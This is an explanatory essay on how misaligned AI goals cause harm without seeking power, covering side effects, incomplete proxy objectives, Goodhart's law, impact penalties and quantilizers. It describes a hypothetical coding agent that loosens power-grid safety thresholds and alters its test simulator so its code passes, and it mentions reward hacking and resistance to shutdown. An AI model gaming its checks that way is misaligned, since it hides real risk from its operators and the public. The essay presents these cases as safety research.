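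We can tell this sort of damage from a harmful means by asking whether the system's plan would still work if someone prevented the damage. The robot would move its box just as quickly if the vase were unbreakable, but the cancer system's plan would fail if everyone were immune to tumours. A system that does damage only as a side effect therefore has no reason to object when people protect what it is damaging, as long as this doesn't slow it down. That makes side effects easier to prevent once people know about them, but it is difficult to know about them in advance.

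Crude attempts to prevent all side effects can make things worse. Amodei and colleagues consider penalising a robot for any difference between the world's present state and its starting state. They point out that such a robot would also resist changes made by nature or by other agents. A robot that broke vases but had no particular reason to interfere with anyone might, once given this penalty, try to stop its owner from moving the furniture.

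### Wanting the same thing as someone else

People can also come into conflict with a system because both need the same thing. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. If there isn't enough energy for both projects, each has a reason to keep it from the other, even though both would be satisfied if everything were a red cube.

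Grace uses this example to explain instrumental convergence, because energy is useful for almost any project. To get a conflict without convergence, suppose instead that energy is unlimited and the second person wants everything to be blue. They now disagree about the colour of every teapot, and unlimited energy doesn't resolve that. Control over a teapot's colour matters very little to anyone who doesn't care about colours, so this conflict comes entirely from their two particular goals.

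An AI system could easily be in a similar position. Suppose a health service lets a system allocate its donated blood plasma, and the system's goal is to produce as much as possible of a medicine made from plasma. Surgeons also need plasma for patients who are bleeding, but the system will send all of it to the factory that makes the medicine. Unlike the robot with the vase, the system does worse if people protect what it is using up, because every bag they reserve for the surgeons means less medicine.

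The removal test excludes much of this kind of harm. If the system broke into other hospitals' records and diverted their plasma too, it would be gaining a resource that nobody had given it, so the test rules that out and leaves only the misuse of its own allocation. But the test is stricter than a denial of convergence. Even if *most* goals give no reason to take things from people, this system might still have an excellent reason to take plasma.

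Bostrom's book also describes a kind of failure that happens only if the system has a motive to gain resources. In *infrastructure profusion*, a system turns a large part of the reachable world into equipment for its goal. For example, an AI meant to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, converts the solar system into material for computing. Danaher rightly describes this as "the problem of resource acquisition, once again". Without that motive, the AI would just work on the conjecture with the computers it has.

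Danaher presents infrastructure profusion as a special case of perverse instantiation, which makes it easy to miss the difference between this system and the one that makes people smile. In reading-group notes, Grace suggests that building infrastructure is less worthwhile for a system with a short time horizon or a goal that takes few resources, because the system can pursue the goal directly. These features would do much less to protect us from the paralysed faces, because the system chooses paralysis as a quick way to get a smile with few resources.

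### Is this convergence under another name?

Giving people tumours and using up plasma are both instrumental goals. A defender of instrumental convergence could therefore object that these examples rely on convergence even though they are meant to exclude it.

The answer depends on how many different goals would give a system a reason to do the harm. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compare a convergent goal to refuelling a car. Drivers go to many different places, but almost all of them have to stop for fuel. A driver may also have to turn down a particular farm track because her friend lives there. If cars stopped needing fuel, we would expect fewer visits to petrol stations but just as many to the farm.

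Suppose we change the cancer system's final goal to computing digits of pi and leave everything else the same. The system no longer has any reason to cause tumours, but it still has a use for electricity. Convergence is a claim about things like electricity, which are useful for many different goals. That claim could be false even though a particular goal gives a system a very strong reason to do something awful.

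If harm depends on a system's particular goal, we have much less reason to expect a catastrophe from a misaligned system that we know nothing else about. The system might only be slightly too enthusiastic about green tea, which is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger comes from indifference rather than malice, and that indifference is dangerous because of convergence. If they are right, we can predict trouble without knowing a system's goal. But nobody could predict the tumours without knowing that the system was trying to cure cancer.

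A more troubling version of the complaint is that a system willing to give people tumours to find a cure is unlikely to let anyone switch it off before it has found one, because it judges plans only by their results. If so, a system that used such harmful means without also seeking power would be rare.

This is plausible for a system that judges everything by results. But it doesn't show that the tumours depend on resisting shutdown, and people might separate the two, for example by giving the system a great deal of power. A system that already runs every cancer trial has less to gain by seeking more control, though it would still prefer not to be switched off. Developers could also train it to accept shutdown. This may be hard, but they can say in advance what they want it to accept, whereas they can't list every vase. If they succeeded at that but failed at the rest, the system would stop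 as soon as someone told it to, but it would do a lot of damage before then.

### How much power the system needs

None of this harm can happen unless the system is able to act on its goal. If it doesn't seek power, people must have given it enough. Amodei and colleagues observe that systems that only make recommendations usually have limited potential to cause harm, whereas those that directly control something like an industrial process can cause harm that people can't necessarily correct or oversee. The same mistake can be a nuisance in one job and a disaster in another:

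| What the system aims at | With very little delegated power | With a great deal |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite of what people prefer | It writes obscene text in a training run. | It sets drug doses in hundreds of hospitals and picks the worst ones. |
| The fastest possible cure for cancer | It proposes the tumour trials to an ethics committee, which says no. | It runs the trials itself. |
| Victory on points in a war game | It destroys an imaginary country. | It commands real missiles. |
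| As much of one medicine as possible | It recommends a plasma budget that the surgeons reject. | It sends all the plasma to the factory. |

Grace is somewhat reassured that power depends on other people. She points out that what people can do today varies enormously with whether others employ, pay or listen to them, and that people may choose not to give AI systems many of these advantages. This limits the harm only if people do withhold them. A company that hopes to save money on doctors or dispatchers has an obvious reason to give a system more control, especially if the system has never shown signs of seeking it.

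It can also be hard to tell how much control someone has handed over. Amodei and colleagues discuss penalising a robot for its *empowerment*, a measure of how much its possible actions can influence what happens next. The penalty is meant to discourage the robot from getting into positions where it could easily do damage, such as carrying a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. But they note that the measure would badly underrate a button that cuts off the electricity to a million houses, because the choice between pressing it and not pressing it is only one bit of empowerment.

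The arguments for instrumental convergence mostly treat power as having a wide range of options. An agent that could only choose whether to press a button that blacks out a million homes would have hardly any power in that sense, but it could still cause the blackout without first acquiring anything.

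## What happens when a goal leaves out something people value?

A robot whose only goal is speed will break a vase that is in its way. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which the damage doesn't depend on this kind of accident. In the model, things that people value but leave out of a system's goal end up as bad as they can get, because the system can always use the resources that keep those things from getting worse.

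Stuart Russell had already argued informally that if a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it can change, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and one of those variables may be something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out when this happens and when it leaves people worse off.

### The model and its first theorem

The model describes the world with *L* numbers, each measuring how much there is of an attribute that people value, such as health or leisure. True value goes up whenever one attribute goes up and the others stay the same. But increasing any attribute uses up limited resources, so beyond a certain point people can have more of one only by having less of another. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.

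People can't list everything they value, so they give the system a *proxy objective*, a score that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes. The score rises whenever any of those *J* attributes rises. The system then changes the world gradually, within the resource limit, to bring the score as close as it can to the highest possible level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the system works.

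Theorem 1 is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. To prove it, suppose that some omitted attribute is still above its floor. The system can lower that attribute slightly without affecting the score, then raise the score by spending the freed resources on a mentioned attribute. So the score wasn't at its highest, and the world hadn't settled.

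This isn't necessarily bad. When a city closes its last telegraph office, its telegraph service falls to its minimum, but most residents are probably better off because the money is spent on other things. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state in Theorem 1 may even be the best possible.

### When a useful proxy starts to do harm

The paper's main example is a system that ranks content for the users of a website. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of these four attributes. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. To represent users' limited attention, the model requires the squares of the four attributes to add up to at most 100.

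To get definite figures, we can set every floor at 0 and suppose that revenue always equals engagement and diversity always equals well-being. The system starts from a ranking that is good for diversity and well-being:

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

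The proxy works very well at first. As the score rises from 2 to 10, true value rises from 16 to its maximum of 20. After that, true value falls as the score keeps rising. When the score reaches 14, true value is back to 16, but the system continues. It raises the score by another 0.14, which lowers true value by almost 1.9.

The last step sacrifices so much diversity because the resources an attribute requires grow with the square of its level. Raising an attribute from 7 takes far more resources than the system frees by lowering another from 1 by the same amount. At that point, the system has to give up about seven units of diversity for each extra unit of revenue. The designers would never agree to this, but the score doesn't include diversity, so the system makes the trade for any gain in revenue. In the paper's version of the example, true value eventually falls below its starting level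 whichever two attributes the designers choose for the proxy.

### How far the harm can go

The loss stops at 14.1 only because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. For an example where the floor matters more, suppose four attributes share a fixed total of 20 and true value is the sum of their natural logarithms. A logarithm changes slowly when a number is large but falls without limit as the number approaches zero, so it is a reasonable way to model the value of things people can't do without, such as food. The proxy is the sum of the logarithms of only two of the attributes.

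Equal shares of 5 give a true value of about 6.4, the best possible. If the omitted attributes can fall as low as 0.01, the system lowers them to that level and true value ends at about −4.6. With a limit of 0.0001, true value ends at about −13.8. The lower limit raises the system's score only from 4.603 to 4.605.

Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which a proxy can do harm without limit:

- *Compactness*: choose any level of true value, and consider all the states that are at least that good and that the resource limit allows. These states must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that if we keep changing the world in any one direction, we eventually reach a state that is either unaffordable or worse than the level we chose.
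- *A low enough floor*: at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

If compactness holds, for any proxy that leaves something out and any level of true value, however bad, there is a floor low enough that the system will end up at or below that level. Without compactness, this is not guaranteed.

The proof uses the same trade as Theorem 1. For any chosen level of true value, compactness ensures that the set of feasible states at least that good contains one with the highest proxy score. From that state, the system could still lower an omitted attribute and use the resources to raise a mentioned one, provided the floor is low enough, which would give it a higher score than any state in the set. A system that keeps raising its score must therefore leave the set, and every feasible state outside it is worse than the chosen level.

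Diminishing returns tend to produce compactness, because adding more to the same attribute eventually achieves almost nothing. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) gives an example without diminishing returns. Two attributes share a total of 5, and people always value one exactly twice as much as the other. If the proxy includes only the more valuable attribute, every transfer towards it makes people better off, so the proxy cannot be harmful, wherever the floor is set.

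Both numerical illustrations simplify the paper's assumptions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that lowering an attribute always frees resources, but a sum of squares rises as an attribute falls further below zero. They also assume that true value is defined at every level, but logarithms are undefined for zero and negative numbers.

A final value of −13.8 is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose two comparisons in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. The first is with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the system. A system that does worse than this is detrimental, while one that does better is at most suboptimal, even if it falls far short of the ideal. The second is with a world that develops independently of what people want, and so lacks both the benefits of past human effort and lucky matches such as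 the one between our lungs and the air. The closer a system brings us to that world, the more catastrophic its performance is. In the website example, if the ranking would otherwise have stayed the same, the system becomes detrimental when true value falls below 16. Whether a value of 14.1 is catastrophic depends on the value of an arbitrary ranking that ignores users.

### Control is an assumption of the model

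The system in these examples never gains any resources. The limit stays at 100 in one case and 20 in the other. The system also doesn't protect itself or resist anyone, since nobody in the basic model tries to stop it. When it takes resources away from well-being to improve one particular score, it is redistributing a total it already controls rather than grabbing more.

The model assumes that the system can change every attribute people value, including the ones its designers forgot. This is a very large assumption, and nothing in the model accounts for where the ability comes from. The theorems therefore can't show that a system with limited delegated power would do harm on this scale.

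The outcome depends heavily on how much the system controls. If the website's system cannot affect well-being, which stays at 7, it drives diversity to 0 and raises revenue and engagement to about 5.05 each. True value rises from 16 to 17.1, which is less than it could have been, but people are better off even though the proxy is just as incomplete as before. Neth also notes that a lack of control can prevent this kind of failure, though he thinks it would be unwise to rely on it.

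So the model supports the conclusion that an AI system that never seeks power can still be disastrous if people hand it control of nearly everything they value and its goal omits some of those things.

### Which assumptions matter

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) first appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that publishes its referees' reports. One referee complains that the paper's assumptions about strict increases "are doing a lot of work". The referee paraphrases Theorem 2 as something close to a tautology: unless we can move arbitrarily far without making things arbitrarily bad, moving arbitrarily far will make them arbitrarily bad. That doesn't make the theorem false, but it means most of the disagreement has to be about whether its assumptions fit the real world.

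The assumption that lowering an omitted attribute always frees something useful is often false. A system that maximises advertising revenue gains nothing by killing the fish in a distant lake. It may even need some of the things its goal leaves out. If miserable users close their accounts, the system has a reason to look after their well-being, at least until it finds another way to keep them. The theorem is most worrying for things that compete with the goal for the same money, land, time or attention.

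The score must also keep rising with every attribute the goal mentions. A goal such as delivering one quart of milk doesn't meet this condition, because the system can't raise its score any further once it has delivered the milk. It might break something on the way, but it gains nothing by reducing everything else to its minimum.

Neth thinks compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because a high floor can prevent harm even when compactness holds. In his example, the resource limit is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, true value is *x* + *y*, and the proxy is just *x*. The system ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at 0. Someone who started with 3 of each is worse off, since true value falls from 6 to 4.25, but someone who started with 2 of each is slightly better off, since it rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases. The condition is too strong because it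 excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, and proxies can clearly do harm even when such a limit exists.

He proposes a condition, *Actual Balance*, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that a system that finishes optimising its proxy will leave people worse off than they are now. The condition is very plausible for clean air, but less obviously true for a varied selection of videos. Harm can also occur when Actual Balance fails. In the website example, the starting point is worth 16 and the best state without any diversity is worth 17.3, so it fails there, but the system still ends at 14.1.

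The theorems also describe what happens if optimisation continues to the end, but not how long that takes. A system that stopped at a score of 10 would have been perfect. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that trained systems don't fully satisfy even the objective used in their training, so a real system may never reach the worst state. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a modest proxy can remain useful if the system's capabilities are limited enough.

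However, harm can begin long before optimisation is complete. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how language models in training can improve by the true standard and then get worse, even as their proxy score keeps rising. This decline isn't inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that under certain conditions true reward has at most one turning point, so it may rise throughout. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) considers the trivial case of a proxy that overrates every option by the same amount. Optimising this proxy harder does no harm because it still ranks the options correctly.

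Designers can revise the proxy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that under favourable conditions regular human revisions can keep true value rising. But somebody has to notice that well-being is falling, and the designers left well-being out because it was hard to measure.

Including everything people value in the goal wouldn't solve the problem by itself. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. If people would hate a state in which no attribute can rise unless another falls, some proxy of this kind leads to it. For example, a restaurant system that cares about both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction could sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

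On the website, if the proxy gives diversity and well-being half their proper weight, true value ends at about 19, close to the best possible. At a tenth of their proper weight, it ends at about 15.5, which is worse than doing nothing. The break-even point is one-seventh of their proper weight. This suggests that quite large errors in a goal's weights can be tolerable, as long as the goal doesn't give almost no weight to something people value. Cross and colleagues show that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't estimate how likely training is to produce one.

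### Telling the system to leave everything else alone

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider requiring the system to keep all the omitted attributes exactly as they are, so that designers don't have to say how much every attribute matters. If the system also values the mentioned attributes correctly, given the present level of everything else, then any rise in its score is an equal rise in true value, and the proxy can't do harm.

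The remedy may also prevent most of the improvement. On the website, diversity and well-being start at 7 each and use 98 of the 100 units. If the system must keep them at 7, revenue and engagement can't rise above 1 each, and true value stays at 16. True value could rise to 20 only because the system gave up some diversity and well-being. The remedy works much better when there are spare resources. If revenue and engagement started at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 5 each, true value would start at 12, and the system could reach the best state without changing diversity or well-being.

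Telling a system to preserve things that nobody has listed is also hard. Researchers have mostly tried to limit a system's overall effect on the world instead, and to measure that effect they have to choose what to compare the world with. The starting state is a poor choice because the system would then resist changes it didn't cause, like the robot that tries to stop its owner from moving the furniture. Another NeurIPS referee points out that such a system would have to keep cutting a growing tree to hold it at the same height.

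*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) discusses other baselines. One is the world as it would be if the system had never acted, which allows the tree to grow. But if a medical system saves a patient who would otherwise have died, her survival is a side effect of the treatment under this baseline, and the system could reduce its measured impact by letting her die afterwards. The paper instead compares each action with doing nothing at that step, as several earlier methods do.

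One of those methods is *attainable utility preservation*, which Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe in detail. The designers choose a set of other goals and penalise each action for changing how well the system could achieve them:

penalty = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*₀)|.

Here *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is how well the system could do at the *i*th other goal after taking action *a* in state *s*, and *a*₀ is the baseline action, such as doing nothing. The system's reward is its ordinary reward minus a multiple of the scaled penalty. If one of the other goals requires an intact vase, breaking the vase makes that goal impossible and the system loses reward. The penalty also counts increases in the system's ability to achieve the other goals, so it can discourage the system from gaining power.

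Designers hope that an action with large effects on many different goals will usually have a large effect on what people really want, so they don't need to know exactly what that is. But an action could ruin something people value and hardly change the system's ability to achieve any of the chosen goals. The designers would then have left that thing out of both the system's own goal and the goals they chose for measuring its effects.

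Overman and Bayati list three more practical limitations. The designers have to calculate the best achievable result for each of the other goals, they have no principled way to set the size of the penalty, and they get no guarantee about how often the system will still do something undesirable. Overman and Bayati's own method replaces these calculations with scores from a group of overseers and adjusts the strictness of the penalty as mistakes are discovered.

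Impact measures are also mostly limited to simple environments such as grid worlds, because they require the state of the world to be observable (*AI Agents Should be Regulated*, 2025). An agent with access to the internet can't observe most of what it might affect.

More recently, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) studied caution more directly by training small language models to ask for confirmation before using tools with risky effects. Models that never saw a description of those effects associated asking with the names of particular tools, and lost much of the habit when given new tools. A model can therefore learn to be careful with the things its designers thought of but not with others.

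*HarvestBench* (2026) proposes a test close to the situation in Theorem 1. A language-model agent has a task that doesn't mention animals, and it has to use extra fuel to avoid killing them. If the agent's only goals were to complete the task and save fuel, it would kill them to save even a tiny amount of fuel.

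## Does greater competence turn a slightly wrong goal into a catastrophe?

A system with a wrong goal may do little harm if it is bad at pursuing that goal. As it becomes more capable, it achieves more of what the goal literally specifies, including any parts nobody wanted. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable system would cause a catastrophe by pursuing almost any goal of a very common type. Their argument applies however the goal is wrong, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers only goals that leave out something people value.

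The common type is a *consequentialist objective*, which scores outcomes regardless of the actions that produced them. For example, designers might reward a system for curing cancer. This is appealing because they don't need to know how to find the cure.

### A coding agent on the power grid

Marklund and colleagues imagine a utility company that has a coding agent maintain the software for an energy grid. The agent scores well if there are few outages and its code passes regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. There are now fewer outages, but there is a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

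An incompetent agent couldn't do this. If it acted at random, it would probably cause only small problems, because even writing a change that the company would accept takes considerable skill. The agent in the example doesn't seek power, since it needs only the access that the company gave it. Altering the simulator is a goal-specific means, because it would be useless to an agent whose score didn't depend on those tests.

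The company could add a penalty for altering the simulator. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can typically rule out any particular failure once they have identified it, but they think there are too many possible failures to list in advance. In their main theorem, they try to measure this difficulty by asking how much information about people's preferences a safe goal would have to contain.

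### What counts as a catastrophe

In the model, every outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1, which measures how much the designers like it, and a proxy reward, which the system maximises. The designers must choose the proxy reward before the system learns what the world is like. The system then learns exactly how the world would respond to each of its plans and carries out the plan with the highest expected proxy reward.

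Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines, as they do in their work on defining catastrophic performance. One is the *contemporary value*, the best we can expect from a plan that uses no information about the world or about people's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but leaves people with the world they already had.

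The *primordial value* is the best we can expect if a fully capable system maximises a reward that has nothing to do with people's preferences. For example, the reward could be a number that an untrained network assigns to each of the robot's camera images. A superintelligent robot would do whatever it could to see the images with the highest numbers, and the resulting world might look nothing like ours. Marklund and colleagues consider situations where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is far above it.

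In this model, performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the two baselines. The threshold can be set just below the contemporary value, and then a slight decline from today would count as a catastrophe, even if it were temporary and nobody died.

### How much information a safe goal needs

Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the information about the true reward that the proxy must contain if the system is to reach the threshold:

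information ≥ *D*(*t*, *b*) / *a*.

Here *t* is the safety threshold, and *b* is a baseline term equal to the primordial value plus half a standard deviation. *D* measures how far apart they are, in bits:

*D*(*t*, *b*) = *t* log₂(*t*/*b*) + (1 − *t*) log₂((1 − *t*)/(1 − *b*)).

The *attainability* of an outcome is the probability that a capable system could bring about that exact outcome if it tried, averaged over the ways the world might turn out. The number *a* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome.

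To see where the formula comes from, suppose we are writing a guidebook for a traveller who will land in one of a million cities, and we don't know which. One hotel in 100 is safe, and the traveller always stays at the local hotel the guidebook ranks highest. If our rankings contain no information about safety, she has a 1 per cent chance of a safe night. To raise her chance to 50 per cent, we need at least 2.3 bits of information per city, or 2.3 million bits in total. The hotels are like outcomes, and the city where she lands is like the world the system is in, which determines the outcomes it can bring about.

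The 2.3 bits come from the formula for *D*. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, it gives 0.5 log₂(50) + 0.5 log₂(0.505), which is about 2.82 − 0.49. Dividing by the attainability gives the total:

| Attainability | Minimum information | Equivalent in plain text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 23 bits | Three letters |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits (0.3 megabytes) | A book of about 50,000 words |
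| 1 in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits (0.3 terabytes) | A million such books |

Whether the amount of information is prohibitive, as Marklund and colleagues say, depends on the row. A company could easily write a 50,000-word book about what it wants, but it would have much more trouble supplying the amount in the last row. If people supplied that much by choosing between pairs of options, each choice would provide at most one bit, so everyone on Earth would have to make about 290 choices.

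The baseline term makes much less difference. Lowering it from 0.01 to one in a trillion would raise *D* only from 2.3 bits to about 19.

Marklund and colleagues suggest much bigger numbers for the coding agent. In their example, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, and they say that specifying just one might take terabytes. A goal would need a contingency plan containing perhaps millions or billions of safe outcomes, because most would turn out to be unattainable. But the theorem is about the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, not to write it out in full. If one outcome in a trillion is safe, picking one out takes only about 40 bits. It would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were extraordinarily rare. That could be true of all possible records, since most are gibberish, but it is much less obvious for the records that a system could actually bring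 about.

### Do the theorem's assumptions hold?

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. The system could then learn that a blackout at three o'clock is bad without learning anything about a blackout at one minute past three. Similarly, we couldn't put any advice in the guidebook that applies to every city, so we would have to research each one separately.

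Theorem 2 relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups whose members are equally good, though the system still can't infer how good one group is from how good another is. It is as if the hotels belonged to chains, and all the hotels in a chain were equally safe. The formula stays the same, except that *a* is now the probability that the system can bring about at least one outcome in the most attainable group. If a safe chain has a hotel in almost every city, we only have to name that chain.

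Marklund and colleagues think that generalising in this way is unlikely to solve the problem. They consider a case in which the system can bring about either every outcome in a group of similar outcomes or none of them. This is like putting all of a chain's hotels in the same city, so knowing about chains doesn't help us with other cities. But if each chain has a million hotels scattered at random among the million cities, it has a hotel in about 63 per cent of them, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to about 3.7.

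The scattered chains seem closer to the truth for many things people want. There are many ways to keep a power grid running safely, and some are available in almost any weather. But a low minimum doesn't show that a short goal would be safe, because a goal may need far more than the minimum.

The theorem also assumes that the outcomes a system can bring about are no better or worse, on the whole, than the ones it can't. This is doubtful as well, because people have arranged much of the world so that what they want is easy to get.

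Another assumption is that the system finds the best plan for its proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers often stop training early and then deploy a system that no longer learns, so it isn't explicitly maximising anything. It could still behave as if it were.

### Does the argument rely on convergence after all?

The theorem is alarming only if maximising an arbitrary reward would be disastrous. Marklund and colleagues give an informal reason to expect this, but they don't prove it.

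Like instrumental convergence, this claim applies to almost any goal, but it concerns outcomes instead of means. We can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, so a world that a system arranged without regard for us would probably be terrible to live in. That could be true even if every goal required completely different means.

However, the system also has to be able to rearrange the world, and here convergence may become relevant again. The robot could satisfy its untrained network by holding a printed picture in front of its camera, which wouldn't hurt anyone. For this to end in disaster, the robot must have a reason to do more, such as guarding the picture forever or taking control of whatever might disturb it, and convergence supplies reasons of this sort.

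We don't need convergence if people have already given the system enough power. A system that can only adjust the brightness of a screen can't bring about many terrible outcomes, whatever its goal, so its two baselines are close together, whereas a system that controls every power station in a country can bring about many. If the baseline term were 0.45 instead of 0.01, with an attainability of one in a million and the same threshold of 0.5, the minimum would fall from 2.3 million bits to about 7,000, or roughly 150 words. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that have been given a lot of power. For other systems, we need an extra reason to expect that they will get it.

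### Why rare errors matter

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking what it was meant to track once someone optimises it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the harm from optimising a measure depends heavily on how common very large errors in the measure are.

Suppose a system can choose among 1,000 plans, whose true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10. Its ratings are exactly right, except that one random plan gets an extra 100 points by mistake. If the system picks at random from the 100 highest-rated plans, the average quality of its choice is about 9.5, because only one of the 100 is there by mistake. If it is more selective and always picks the highest-rated plan, it gets the misrated one every time, and the average quality falls to 5, the same as if it had ignored the ratings and picked from all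 1,000 plans at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat the measure as the true goal plus an error. If both follow a bell curve, very large errors are so rare that a higher score still indicates a better option, although the connection gradually weakens. If the errors follow a power law, very large ones are much more common. When the true goal also has an upper limit, a high enough score mostly indicates a large error, and selecting for even higher scores makes things worse.

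This can happen with surprisingly mild selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than roughly the top half of the options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely takes a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are for unfavourable errors. If the goal can take very large values, selection may become counterproductive only when it is much stricter, or not at all.

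As long as errors in the score have nothing to do with quality, selecting for a high score can't make the expected result worse than a random choice from the same options. Whether a random choice would be catastrophic depends on the options. Choosing at random among things that competent engineers might do is usually fine, but choosing at random among everything a superintelligent system could do to the Earth might not be.

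A slightly wrong goal is much more dangerous if its largest errors are about the worst options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the expected true value can then fall without limit as the system becomes more selective, even if the errors average zero and vary equally at every level of quality. The coding agent has a problem of this kind, because its score overrates loose safety thresholds, which also make a catastrophic blackout more likely.

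They also simulated a recommendation system whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the system has already shown. The designers' test underestimated this effect. Among 100,000 candidate algorithms, test scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8. The highest true score was 56,539, but the algorithm with the highest test score had a true score of 986. The example is deliberately simple, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard it as compelling evidence about real systems.

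Tests on weaker systems may not reveal these problems. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law, which tend to appear one after another as optimisation becomes more powerful. The last is the adversarial form, in which another agent, or something the system's own optimisation produces, works against the people relying on the measure. This form is hard to observe when optimisation is weak.

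### Limiting how hard the system optimises

If the danger comes from pushing a proxy too far, designers could try pushing it less. Marklund and colleagues prove a result about this that they call *Goldilocks' Law*. The system starts with a harmless mixture of plans and makes those with a high proxy reward more likely:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(*λ* × expected proxy reward).

The number *λ* is the *optimisation pressure*. When *λ* is zero, the system keeps its starting mixture of plans, and as *λ* grows, it gets closer to choosing only the plan with the highest score. According to Goldilocks' Law, however little information the proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy combined with some positive pressure leaves people better off than the contemporary value. The only condition is that some of the starting plans may really be better than others.

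For example, suppose the system starts with an equal chance of choosing an ordinary plan, with a proxy reward of 0 and a true value of 0.5, or a better plan, with a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 0.8. It also has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing a disastrous plan, with a proxy reward of 3 and a true value of −1.

| Optimisation pressure | Chance of the disastrous plan | Expected true value |
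|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.08% | 0.78 |
| 6 | 25% | 0.36 |
| 10 | 99.9% | −1.0 |

A pressure of 3 works very well, but a pressure of 6 is worse than doing nothing. The expected proxy reward rises with each row of the table, so nobody could tell from it when to stop increasing the pressure.

The theorem doesn't give designers a way to work out how hard to optimise their proxy, and the improvement could be tiny. The proof uses a convenient proxy made up of a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise. Developers already use rough versions of the idea when they stop training early or penalise a language model for straying from its original behaviour, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. With either method, they give up some of what a more capable system could have achieved.

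### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor devised the *quantilizer*, which puts a definite limit on the risk, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, designers begin with a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. The system ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10 per cent.

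A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction *q* of actions is at most 1/*q* times as likely to take any given action as a system that imitates the base distribution, so its expected cost is at most 1/*q* times as high. Suppose one in a million of the actions grid engineers might take would cause a $1 trillion blackout. Imitating the engineers then has an expected cost of $1 million per decision. A 0.01-quantilizer makes the blackout at most 100 times as likely, so its expected cost is at most $100 million. A maximiser would cause the blackout every time if doing so got the highest score.

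The guarantee applies to one decision at a time. If a disaster requires ten unusual actions in a row, a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses each action separately could make the whole sequence up to ten billion times as likely. MIRI mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

The base distribution also has to be trustworthy. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilization to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The apple you take is very likely to be safe, but the paper then asks where trusted distributions would come from. People have never done most of the things we might want from a superintelligent system, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to which of those things are safe.

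*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) adds another condition. The guarantee is useful if the goal overlooks costs, but it can fail if the goal also overlooks very large benefits. Suppose half of what engineers do causes 1,000 units of damage, the other half brings 1,000 units of benefit, and the goal ignores both. The engineers break even, but if the damaging actions get higher scores, a 0.5-quantilizer will choose only those.

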